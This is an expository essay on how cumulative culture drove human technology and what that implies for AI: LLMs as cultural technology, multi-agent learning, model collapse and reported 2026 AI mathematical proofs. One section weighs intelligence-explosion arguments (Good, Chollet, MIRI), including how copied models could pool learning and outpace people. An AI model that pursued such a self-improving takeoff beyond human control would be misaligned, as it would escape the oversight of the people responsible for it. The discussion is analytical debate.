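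Researchers disagree about whether toolmaking helped language to evolve. *The origins of language in teaching* argues that early humans needed language to teach close relatives difficult skills. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, compared how 30 beginners learned through imitation, gesture and speech, and took the results as support for a link. Cataldo and colleagues think speech probably evolved for other reasons. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* cites brain scans in which making more advanced stone tools activated areas associated with language. Such scans are weak evidence unless researchers first locate each person's language network. Speech could have become important for technology whatever it first evolved for.

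Speech can also refer to things that are not there. A demonstration teaches what the teacher can show at that moment. A grandmother can describe where her family found water in a drought 40 years ago, or which mushroom killed her uncle, and nobody has to repeat the experience. She can also correct a misunderstanding before it leads to a mistake, because the learner can ask questions. (Words also carry distinctions that earlier speakers found useful, as an earlier section described.)

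Causes are even harder to show. Many communities prepare poisonous manioc safely without knowing why each step is necessary, and their method works as long as nothing changes. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people need the reasons when they have to adapt a technique to new materials or a new place. The British navy, for example, issued lemon juice against scurvy from 1795. The juice worked because of its vitamin C, but doctors credited the acid. This mistake encouraged the navy to switch in the 1860s to Caribbean limes, which were at least as acid but contained much less vitamin C. Scurvy then returned on some long expeditions.

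Language also lets people divide up work. In 1776, Adam Smith described a workshop in which ten men, each doing at most two or three steps, made 48,000 pins a day. He doubted that one untrained man could make 20 a day. Ants divide up work without language, but their roles change slowly through evolution, whereas people can agree on new ones in an afternoon. Specialisation is hard to reconcile with Henrich's model. As Vaesen and colleagues note, it reduces the number of people who learn each skill, yet specialised societies tend to have more complex technology. Specialists have more time to practise, and they can rely on other people for everything else.

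### Writing, printing and science

Speech requires two people to be in the same place at the same time. Writing removed this limit, but the earliest texts from Mesopotamia, from shortly before 3000 BC, were mostly accounts of things like grain and labourers. Writing therefore helped officials coordinate work before it did much to preserve techniques. A community that depends on memory can lose a skill if one generation fails to learn it. Writing later let people learn methods from authors who had died centuries earlier, as scholars did when they translated some Greek mathematics into Arabic and Latin.

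Copying by hand brought back some of the loss that Henrich calls α, especially in diagrams and tables, where a scribe who did not understand the subject could easily make mistakes. Printing from about 1450 gave readers in different cities the same page. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that this let astronomers compare their observations with identical tables and send corrections for the next edition. Adrian Johns has objected that early printed books were often pirated and full of errors, so readers still had to find out which printers to trust. Jeremiah Dittmar found in 2011 that the populations of European cities with a press before 1500 grew about 60% faster over the next century than those of similar cities without one, though population growth is only an indirect sign of better technology.

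Scientific institutions gave people more reason to share what they discovered. A craftsman with a better dye could make money by keeping it secret, but journals, starting with the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, gave credit to people who published their results. Journals also helped people judge which methods worked. Henrich's model assumes that everyone can see who is best. It is easy to see whose arrows fly straight, but much harder to see which doctor's treatment works, since many patients recover anyway. Doctors bled their patients for some 2,000 years. In the 1830s Pierre Louis counted how many patients with pneumonia recovered after early and late bleeding, and found that bleeding helped much less than his colleagues believed. Controlled trials later made such comparisons far more reliable.

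### Insight, energy and skill without words

Individual thinking matters too. In 1765 James Watt realised that the steam engines of his day wasted fuel because they cooled the cylinder with water on every stroke and then had to reheat it. He moved the cooling to a separate chamber. People who copied the best existing engine with small random errors might have taken a very long time to find that solution. Even making a basket takes some understanding of causes. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports an experiment in which teaching was useful, but people also improved their baskets without a teacher, partly by working out from finished ones how someone had made them.

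Watt's case also supports the other side, since he started from an engine that Thomas Newcomen had built more than 50 years earlier. Insights of this kind often occur to several people once the necessary knowledge is available. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The list suggests that few of these depended on one irreplaceable person, though it doesn't show that just anyone could have made them.

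Ideas also needed the right tools and economic conditions to become technology. Watt's engine worked well only after John Wilkinson developed a machine in the 1770s that could bore an accurate cylinder. The engine also needed fuel, and the economic historian Robert Allen argues that steam engines paid off first in Britain because coal was cheap there and labour was expensive. Someone with the same drawings in a country with expensive coal and low wages would have had little reason to build one. Much earlier, farming had helped technology develop by producing a food surplus, which let some people spend their lives on metalwork or mathematics.

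Much skilled technique is also never put into words. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* argues that showing someone how to do something was the decisive step in human teaching, and that it came before language. Showing is still necessary in advanced science. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. The design had been published, but he found no team that had succeeded from the papers alone. The successful teams had all been in contact with people who had already built one, usually through visits or phone calls, and even those people could not always say which details mattered.

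## What collective progress implies for machine intelligence

Researchers who think human technology grew mainly because people learned from one another draw different conclusions about machine intelligence. Some conclude that LLMs, which are trained on what people wrote, are a new kind of library. Others think that no machine could race ahead of humanity on its own, or that machines will become more intelligent in groups, as people did.

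### LLMs as a cultural technology

A cultural technology is a tool, such as writing or a library, that lets people use what other people have learned. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025) that LLMs are tools of this kind and that it is a mistake to see them as agents in the making. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is in effect using thousands of earlier applicants' letters, along with the judgement of the people who rated the model's answers.

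*AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares LLMs with markets. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which leaves out most of the detail but gives people something to act on. The essay calls such a summary a coarse-graining. Macaques create a simple one by exchanging signals of submission, so the troop roughly agrees on who would beat whom without any member having to remember every fight. On this view, an LLM is a coarse-graining of a huge body of text. Like other statistical models, it trades some accuracy in rare situations for better accuracy in common ones, so it is least reliable where there is little text to draw on or the situation is new.

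The same essay says that LLMs connect their users with the people who wrote the training text, and this is more than a metaphor. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated which training texts had most influenced a model's answers. In larger models, these texts tended to resemble the answer in theme rather than in wording.

Farrell and colleagues say that people and other animals, unlike a library, can perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their picture of it and set new goals. Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes the contrast using the historian Jacques Barzun's terms. Intelligence belongs to a living person and dies with her, while intellect is what intelligent people leave behind, such as the alphabet, which a child can use without reinventing it. Shalizi thinks LLMs mechanise intellect and don't have intelligence.

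This is a good account of where an LLM's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't settle whether an LLM can be an agent. A surgeon also gets nearly all her knowledge from other people, and she is an agent. The argument therefore depends on the abilities LLMs are said to lack, and the 2025 paper's description of these is out of date. It says that large models "simply sample and generate text", which is true of the bare text predictor. But a model that plays ARC-AGI-3 has to act to discover the rules and revise its guesses when they fail. Such models still mostly pursue goals people give them, and they keep little of what they learn in use. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could one day have all the abilities of an agent, but they think LLMs are no closer to that than a card catalogue is. That view is hard to maintain about a model that can test its own programs.

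### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Gopnik had already tested the difference between imitation and innovation in 2023, when she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children, adults and LLMs how to do things without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. People associate the ruler with the compass, but the teapot solves the problem. In a separate task, participants just chose the object that went best with the usual tool, and GPT-4 did about as well as people (83.3% against 84.9%). When asked to solve the problem, adults chose the right object 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%. The researchers suggested that learning from text might not be enough for this kind of innovation.

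In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out that the children were further behind the adults than GPT-4 was behind the children, yet nobody concluded that children can't innovate. They wrote 20 new problems, so that the models could not have read the answers, and added another misleading option to each. In one problem, someone has to take a hot cake out of the oven without mittens, using a beach towel, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat or a balloon. In a second experiment, with 296 people, some participants had to choose from nine objects instead of four.

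| | Correct with four options | Correct with nine options |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o, told to assess each option first | 86.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 11% |

With four options, the small difference between people and GPT-4o with a chain of thought could easily be chance. In the first experiment, GPT-4o always chose a wig to sweep a floor, which GPT-3.5 never did. But both models did very badly at choosing a tool to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. Most people chose a ruler, while the models tended to choose a peeler because a ruler isn't sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that what a thin, hard edge does to soft food may be hard to learn without handling such things.

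All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer ones. GPT-4o improved so much on GPT-3.5 that the original result is poor evidence of a lasting limit. The task is also easier than real invention because the right object is always on the list, whereas someone who needs to dig a hole at the beach has to think of using her table tennis racket unprompted.

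### Could one machine take off alone?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, in what he called an intelligence explosion. François Chollet rejected this in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In his own summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that human intelligence is mostly in our civilisation rather than in our brains, and that our environment is now the bottleneck. Civilisation has been improving itself for a long time without such an explosion. A machine cleverer than any person would still depend on the same tools, institutions and experiments as people do. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected intelligence to keep growing linearly.

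The history of technology supports much of this. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) separates an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with things like technological artefacts. Techne has grown enormously in the last 10,000 years, while human brains have hardly changed. But civilisation can't be the whole explanation. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Gua spent nine months with the same toys and conversation around her as the boy, but never learned to say a word.

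The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, made a similar comparison in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the idea that intelligence is a superpower, and the institute replied that human intelligence does look like one from a chimpanzee's point of view. If better brains let one species do far more with culture than another, a machine with a similar advantage over people might do far more with our civilisation than we can.

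MIRI also mentions how fast machines had improved at Go. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself. After three days it beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. It surpassed what human players had worked out over more than 2,000 years. A single learner can therefore sometimes replace a tradition, at least in a game that a computer can simulate perfectly.

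Machines have other advantages over people in building on what others know. A person may need 20 years of education to enter a profession, and her children have to start again. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, and every copy starts with much of the written record. Copies can also pool what they learn during training, because each works on different data and the training program combines the changes to their weights. Once in use, copies can share only text, such as notes. According to the Knight essay, training a frontier LLM also costs so much that companies replace the weights only at long intervals.

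Henrich's model of how skills improve over generations gives a rough idea of what copying is worth. If copies lose nothing, α is zero, and the average skill rises each generation by

β(0.577 + ln N)

With 1,000 learners, the gain is 7.5β, where β is the spread of the learners' attempts. With a million, it is 14.4β, so multiplying the number of learners by a thousand roughly doubles the rate of progress. The spread is likely to be smaller among copies of one model, because they tend to try similar things. If their spread is β/2, a million copies gain 7.2β, slightly less than 1,000 more varied learners. These numbers only illustrate how much variety can matter.

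Chollet's essay is therefore a better argument against a lone machine than against rapid progress. It applies less well to a million cooperating copies, and people living with the results might not care whether one machine or many produced them. But copying does not shorten the time it takes to find out what works outside the computer, so that bottleneck remains.

### Intelligence as a society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, share Chollet's doubts about a single all-powerful machine but still expect an intelligence explosion. (Evans also co-wrote the Science paper with Farrell and Gopnik.) They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual minds. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not understand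 the economy that the accounts helped to run. The three researchers expect billions of people to work with an even larger number of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies and combine the results. The researchers therefore argue that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves, and they give the example of a court, which works because it has defined roles such as judge and jury, whoever fills them.

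Part of their evidence is the work on "societies of thought" in reasoning models, which is weak support for such a broad theory. They also make the disputed claim that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of the habitat. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Most progress in AI so far has come from better individual models. How models are organised may matter more once they are good enough, much as human culture depended on brains that could learn a language.

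*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) gives a more specific reason why machines might need one another. It argues that the bottleneck in AI is moving from absorbing existing data to producing new data. A model trained on a fixed collection of text can learn only from what is in it. Reinforcement learning lets a system produce its own data, but in a small, unchanging world the system soon finds something that works and repeats it, so the data stop being new.

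Other learners can prevent this by changing the problem. A beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win, and so would get no reward to learn from. If two beginners play each other, each improvement by one gives the other a slightly harder task. But competition alone also runs out of novelty, because strong players of a two-player game settle on a small set of strategies. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think that lasting progress needs competition, cooperation, learning from others and institutions together. Their goal is compounding innovation, in which each innovation creates opportunities for the next, and they acknowledge that no artificial system had achieved it.

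Their example of the limits of a fixed record is the double-slit experiment, in which light passing through two narrow slits forms a pattern of bright and dark bands. They say an algorithm trained on everything people knew beforehand could not have predicted the result. This is slightly overstated. Christiaan Huygens had proposed in the 17th century that light was a wave, and Thomas Young drew on what he knew about sound and water waves. A model trained on the same knowledge might have predicted the bands too. But that knowledge also included Newton's theory that light consists of particles, and it took experiments to settle which prediction was right.

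### Do groups of LLMs accumulate improvements?

Improvements accumulate only if later generations do better than earlier ones. If the group is responsible for the gains, later generations should also do better than a model that trains alone.

In a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, LLM agents played a game in which they could give resources to one another. After each generation, the most successful half survived and advised new agents. Over ten generations, cooperation and payoffs rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o, while those based on Gemini 1.5 did not reliably improve. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that the design could not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that new agents may drift towards certain strategies regardless of which agents survive. A control group without selection would have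 shown whether this happened, and the 2026 study includes one.

*GlossoGen* (2026) tests transmission more directly. LLM agents invented new languages, and some of these passed to new agents, including agents that could not have built them alone. Such transmission is an important part of the definition of cumulative culture. The paper concludes only that LLMs have "the requisite ingredients" for cumulative culture, since improving the language with each generation is a further step.

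The clearest evidence of improvement comes from Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*. Four small models, with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, took part in repeated rounds:

1. The system generates problems near the limit of what the group can solve.
2. Each model solves them independently.
3. All the other models check each solution, and the system discards it unless they all approve.
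4. The models compare the surviving solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory.
5. Once 1,024 approved solutions have accumulated, every model trains on them.

The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. The middle column shows the best result from six methods that train a model without a group.

| Model | Before | Best method without a group | With the group |
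|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

The models improved by 8.8 to 18.9 points when they trained as a group, but training alone produced much of the same gain, and the group's advantage was 2.9 to 6.5 points. Mixed groups also improved faster than groups of similar models. The strongest model gained too, so the group did more than pass its best member's knowledge to the others.

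Zhuang then removed one part of the system at a time. Without the shared memory, the average score fell from 54.8 to 49.6. Without peer checking, it fell to 37.8. The four models had averaged 41.5 before they started, so learning from one another's unchecked solutions made them worse.

Zhuang chose mathematics because its answers are clearly right or wrong, and the same procedure might fail in subjects where they aren't. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. The smallest model's AIME score improved by 63%, but only from 3.0% to 4.9%, which is less than one extra problem out of 30. The models moved closer to what larger models could already do, so the experiment shows that a group can build up known skills, but not that it can go beyond what people or larger models had already worked out.

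### Training on text that models wrote

As models write more of the web, later models will train on more of their text. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite early evidence from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that a model trained on its own output loses the rare words, facts and styles in the tails of the distribution.

Suppose one in 1,000 sentences generated by a language model mentions a rare bird, and a new model is trained only on a sample of 1,000 of those sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Once the bird has disappeared, later models trained the same way can't recover it from the text. Common subjects hardly ever disappear this way, but each generation of models tends to retain less about unusual ones.

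In a study published in Nature in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a small language model, the first on Wikipedia articles and each later one on text written by the generation before it. The text got steadily worse, but much less so when they kept 10% of the original articles in each round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that adding model-written text to the human text, instead of replacing it, prevents this deterioration. In a simple mathematical case where each generation's data replace the last, the extra error after ten generations is ten times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the extra error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation.

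Developers can keep the text they already have, so a total collapse is unlikely. Zhuang's group shows that model-written text can even improve a model if something reliable selects it. It is less clear that people will keep adding to the record. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen by about a quarter compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot has no reason to post the question, so there is no public discussion for other people or later models to learn from. Farrell and colleagues describe an older version of this problem, in which distributors profit from getting information cheaply but also need people who can afford to produce it.

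Uniformity is another worry, which Simons shares. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) had groups of ten LLM agents rewrite one another's stories for ten generations. The stories in a group grew more alike, fastest when every agent could read all the others' stories. The exception was a group instructed to make its stories as different as possible. The results are preliminary, with five runs for each condition, and they measure similarity, not quality. Uniformity is good when everyone uses the same correct method for long division, but it does harm when nobody yet knows the best method, because it leaves fewer different attempts to choose from. The exception suggests that developers could reduce the problem, and Farrell and colleagues propose letting models with different perspectives debate one another.

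### Testing what the record contains

LLMs share in human culture in one important sense, since they start with much of what people have written down. But that record contains mistakes as well as knowledge, and people found many of the mistakes by acting on them. For example, a hunter who was taught a wrong way to make arrows could find out when the arrows flew badly and missed the deer. People have constantly tested beliefs this way, often without meaning to, but they wrote down only some of the results.

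An LLM trained on all the medical books of 1800 would have recommended bleeding for pneumonia. A million copies of it would have given the same answer, and so would different models that checked one another's answers, since they would all have been trained on the same books. Zhuang's peer checks work because a model can often find a mistake in a calculation by redoing it, but checking against those books would not have revealed that bleeding does little good.

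The analogy with human culture therefore works best for subjects such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can test the results. Machines can then make many attempts, keep what passes and copy it without loss. In medicine, proposing treatments may take little effort, while testing them remains slow and expensive. A million copies of a model could suggest new treatments for pneumonia in an afternoon, but someone would still have to count how many patients recovered, as Pierre Louis did.

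## Whether the systems can discover something new

Pierre Louis's counts showed that bleeding did little for pneumonia, but doctors couldn't learn from them that bacteria cause the disease. Somebody had to think of that explanation first. Critics of LLMs doubt that a model trained on what people have already written could come up with such an idea.

### Why a model might stay inside old ideas

Benjamin Riley thinks AI will never replace existing ideas because it can't become dissatisfied with them. According to Slashdot's summary of his essay, people create knowledge when they become dissatisfied with the metaphors they have.

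According to Transformer, Yuan Cao thinks that the human mind keeps updating a graph of concepts, which may be how people arrived at ideas such as number and entropy. An LLM's weights stay fixed after training, so in his view it can recombine what it has stored but can't produce a truly new idea. His argument overlooks that a model can define a new term in its chain of thought and then reason with it for thousands of lines, much as GPT-6 Astra used its own shorthand on ARC-AGI-3. The model loses the term when the text is gone, but others can still use it if it appears in a published proof.

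The most detailed argument comes from Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Metal expands when it gets hot, so this rail will be longer in July.
- Induction finds a rule in many cases. Someone measures a hundred rails in January and July and concludes that metal expands.
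- Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. Someone sees a buckled rail and guesses that the heat made it expand.

Zahavy thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that a new theory requires. His example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Einstein could not have deduced his principles either, because they were the premises of the theory.

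Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Objects she lets go of seem to fall at the same rate, just as they would under gravity. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which is now called the equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this conclusion by simulating how falling feels, and that an LLM can't do this. He suggests that world-model systems might one day provide this ability, if an AI could run such experiments inside them.

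Zahavy concedes that a modern LLM that started from Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, and might have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. He also thinks an AI could notice that Newton's physics conflicts with Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. But if it can find such a conflict by reading, it doesn't need a prediction error to detect that something is wrong. The facts behind the thought experiment were in print too. It was well known from physics books that all bodies fall at the same rate, and simple mechanics shows that loose objects in an accelerating box appear to do the same. Einstein's contribution was to treat the two situations as equivalent.

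*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) cites Farmer's argument that leaps of this sort may not need a body. Farmer thinks most scientific abduction needs one, but makes an exception for recognising that two separately developed structures are equivalent, for example with the help of a diagram. Einstein's step looks much like that exception. The paper concludes that imagined physical experience may be enough for a leap but doesn't seem necessary in every case.

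*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests part of the question. It defines the leap in four steps and measures the first two: whether a model gives up its usual answer when the stated conditions rule it out, and whether it then finds a correct one. A simple example would be the riddle of the farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, with a boat big enough for all of them. Several models passed, but the researchers supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to decide which conditions a theory of gravity should meet.

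### Three grades of novelty

"Something new" can mean at least three things. Recombination joins existing ideas in a new way, for example by using a known drug against another disease. Solving an open problem means answering a question that people have tried and failed to answer. Forming a new concept or question changes what people work on, as when Bernhard Riemann connected the prime numbers with the zeros of a particular function in 1859.

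The grades overlap, because even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*. An open problem's fame therefore shows how hard people found it, but not how new the ideas in the solution are. Zahavy limits his argument to the physical sciences and expects leaps in mathematics to work differently. Mathematical results therefore can't refute his argument, but they are relevant to the broader claims by Riley and Cao.

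### What a formal proof settles

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, partly because software can check the answers. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which a proof can be written as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the axioms and earlier steps, whether a person or a model wrote it.

A person still has to confirm that the statement in the Lean file matches the real problem. Lean also can't check whether a result matters or has been proved before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he hadn't known about. The literature search was useful, but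 finding existing solutions is less of a discovery than even recombining known ideas.

A year later the situation was very different. The table shows the main results from September to November 2026.

| Result | Announced | Formal proof | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five problems by Erdős | 1 September | Complete | Epoch AI ran the models and the proof checker |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 8 September | Complete | A Cambridge group found that the code and the paper differ |
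| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October | For many of them | Epoch AI lists many solutions to problems in its set |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | Complete | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI approved it |
| Riemann Hypothesis | 20 November | Complete | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it |
| Navier–Stokes, without a force | 20 November | A numerical certificate is missing | None reported |

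### Erdős's problems

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the costs or how much mathematicians helped. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid most of these problems. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help.

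GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none. In extra attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved three more. That brought the total cost to over $220,000, and 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. The test may understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean is itself hard work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier result whose 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines of code to formalise.

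One of the five was Erdős's problem 1, which he posed in 1931 at 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. The largest numbers in these two examples are 8/16 and 7/16 of 2^n, and mathematicians had found sets that lowered the fraction to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be arbitrarily small if n is large enough, so the conjecture is false. Bloom found the argument easier to understand after he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points.

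Astra also disproved problem 74 in all six of its attempts. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. A model that had memorised a proof would be unlikely to produce several different ones, and no solution existed for it to memorise. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need a long time to work out which ideas in the solutions are new.

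By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from manuscripts that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI has said that results in that release could contain errors if they lack a formal proof.

### Three of the Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is to determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced in September that it can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows.

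OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked in the successful group. They ran on an unreleased model, could read a stored copy of the internet and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the central idea to Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who introduced a new method in his 2021 dissertation and developed it with his supervisor, Diego Córdoba. They layered infinitely many smooth solutions to form a new one that reaches infinite speed, but the force this required was not smooth enough for the prize problem. OpenAI's agents overcame that obstacle, which no person had managed to do. The agents clearly solved an open problem, but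 people had supplied the change of approach.

A group led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, in which case Lean has checked only one.

The Yang–Mills result has a similar history. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and half of the prize problem is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, OpenAI's proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The five physicists checked that the Lean code states the right problem, but don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page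 written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published.

The Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous of the three, is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. If it's true, the primes are spread about as evenly as they can be. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof, using several independent checkers (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the code himself, and that the Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of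 at least two years and general acceptance.

Nobody can yet say whether this proof contains a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked, either of which would count as the highest grade of novelty. Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need one or the other (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds more like recombination on a huge scale. Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

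These results count against one version of Riley's claim. According to Córdoba, nobody believed ten years ago that the Navier–Stokes equations could break down in this way. Erdős's conjecture about sums had stood since 1931. A model trained on mathematicians' writing can therefore reach conclusions that most of them did not expect, provided something other than their opinion decides whether it is right. But the results relied on concepts that mathematicians already had, so they don't show that a model can replace a framework.

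### Discovery without a proof checker

In the natural sciences, hypotheses have to be checked by experiment rather than in Lean. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses generated by Google's Co-Scientist. The best-known case concerns pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. In 2025 Co-Scientist proposed that they do this by picking up tails from different viruses, which José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had confirmed but not yet published. But the group had already published in 2023 that the DNA takes tails from viruses, and had given that paper to the system. The remaining step was correct and useful, but it recombined existing ideas.

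A dispute in September 2026 raised the same difficulty. Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the researchers' messages already contained part of the discovery, and only a full record of the conversations could show how much.

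Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using research questions from unpublished papers. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two such questions, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, and a paper's authors may judge a rival version of their own work too harshly. Still, the outcome suggests that agents are better at carrying out research than at judging what would make a result convincing, which no test suite can determine.

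### A model that stops in 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model only on text written up to 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If it succeeded, it could not have remembered the answer, because its training text would predate the theory.

A 1911 cutoff is a poor test of Zahavy's claim. Einstein had the idea of the equivalence principle in 1907 and soon published it, so a model's training text could already include the leap that Zahavy considers decisive. The model would then have to do the long mathematical search, which he thinks an LLM could plausibly manage. A cutoff of 1906 would make a much better test.

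According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, Hassabis has also suggested ending a model's training data before 1905 and asking it for special relativity, which he says current systems "clearly can't" do. That version is easier in one way, because the model would have a clear sign that something was wrong with existing physics. Experiments had already failed to detect the Earth's movement through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light.

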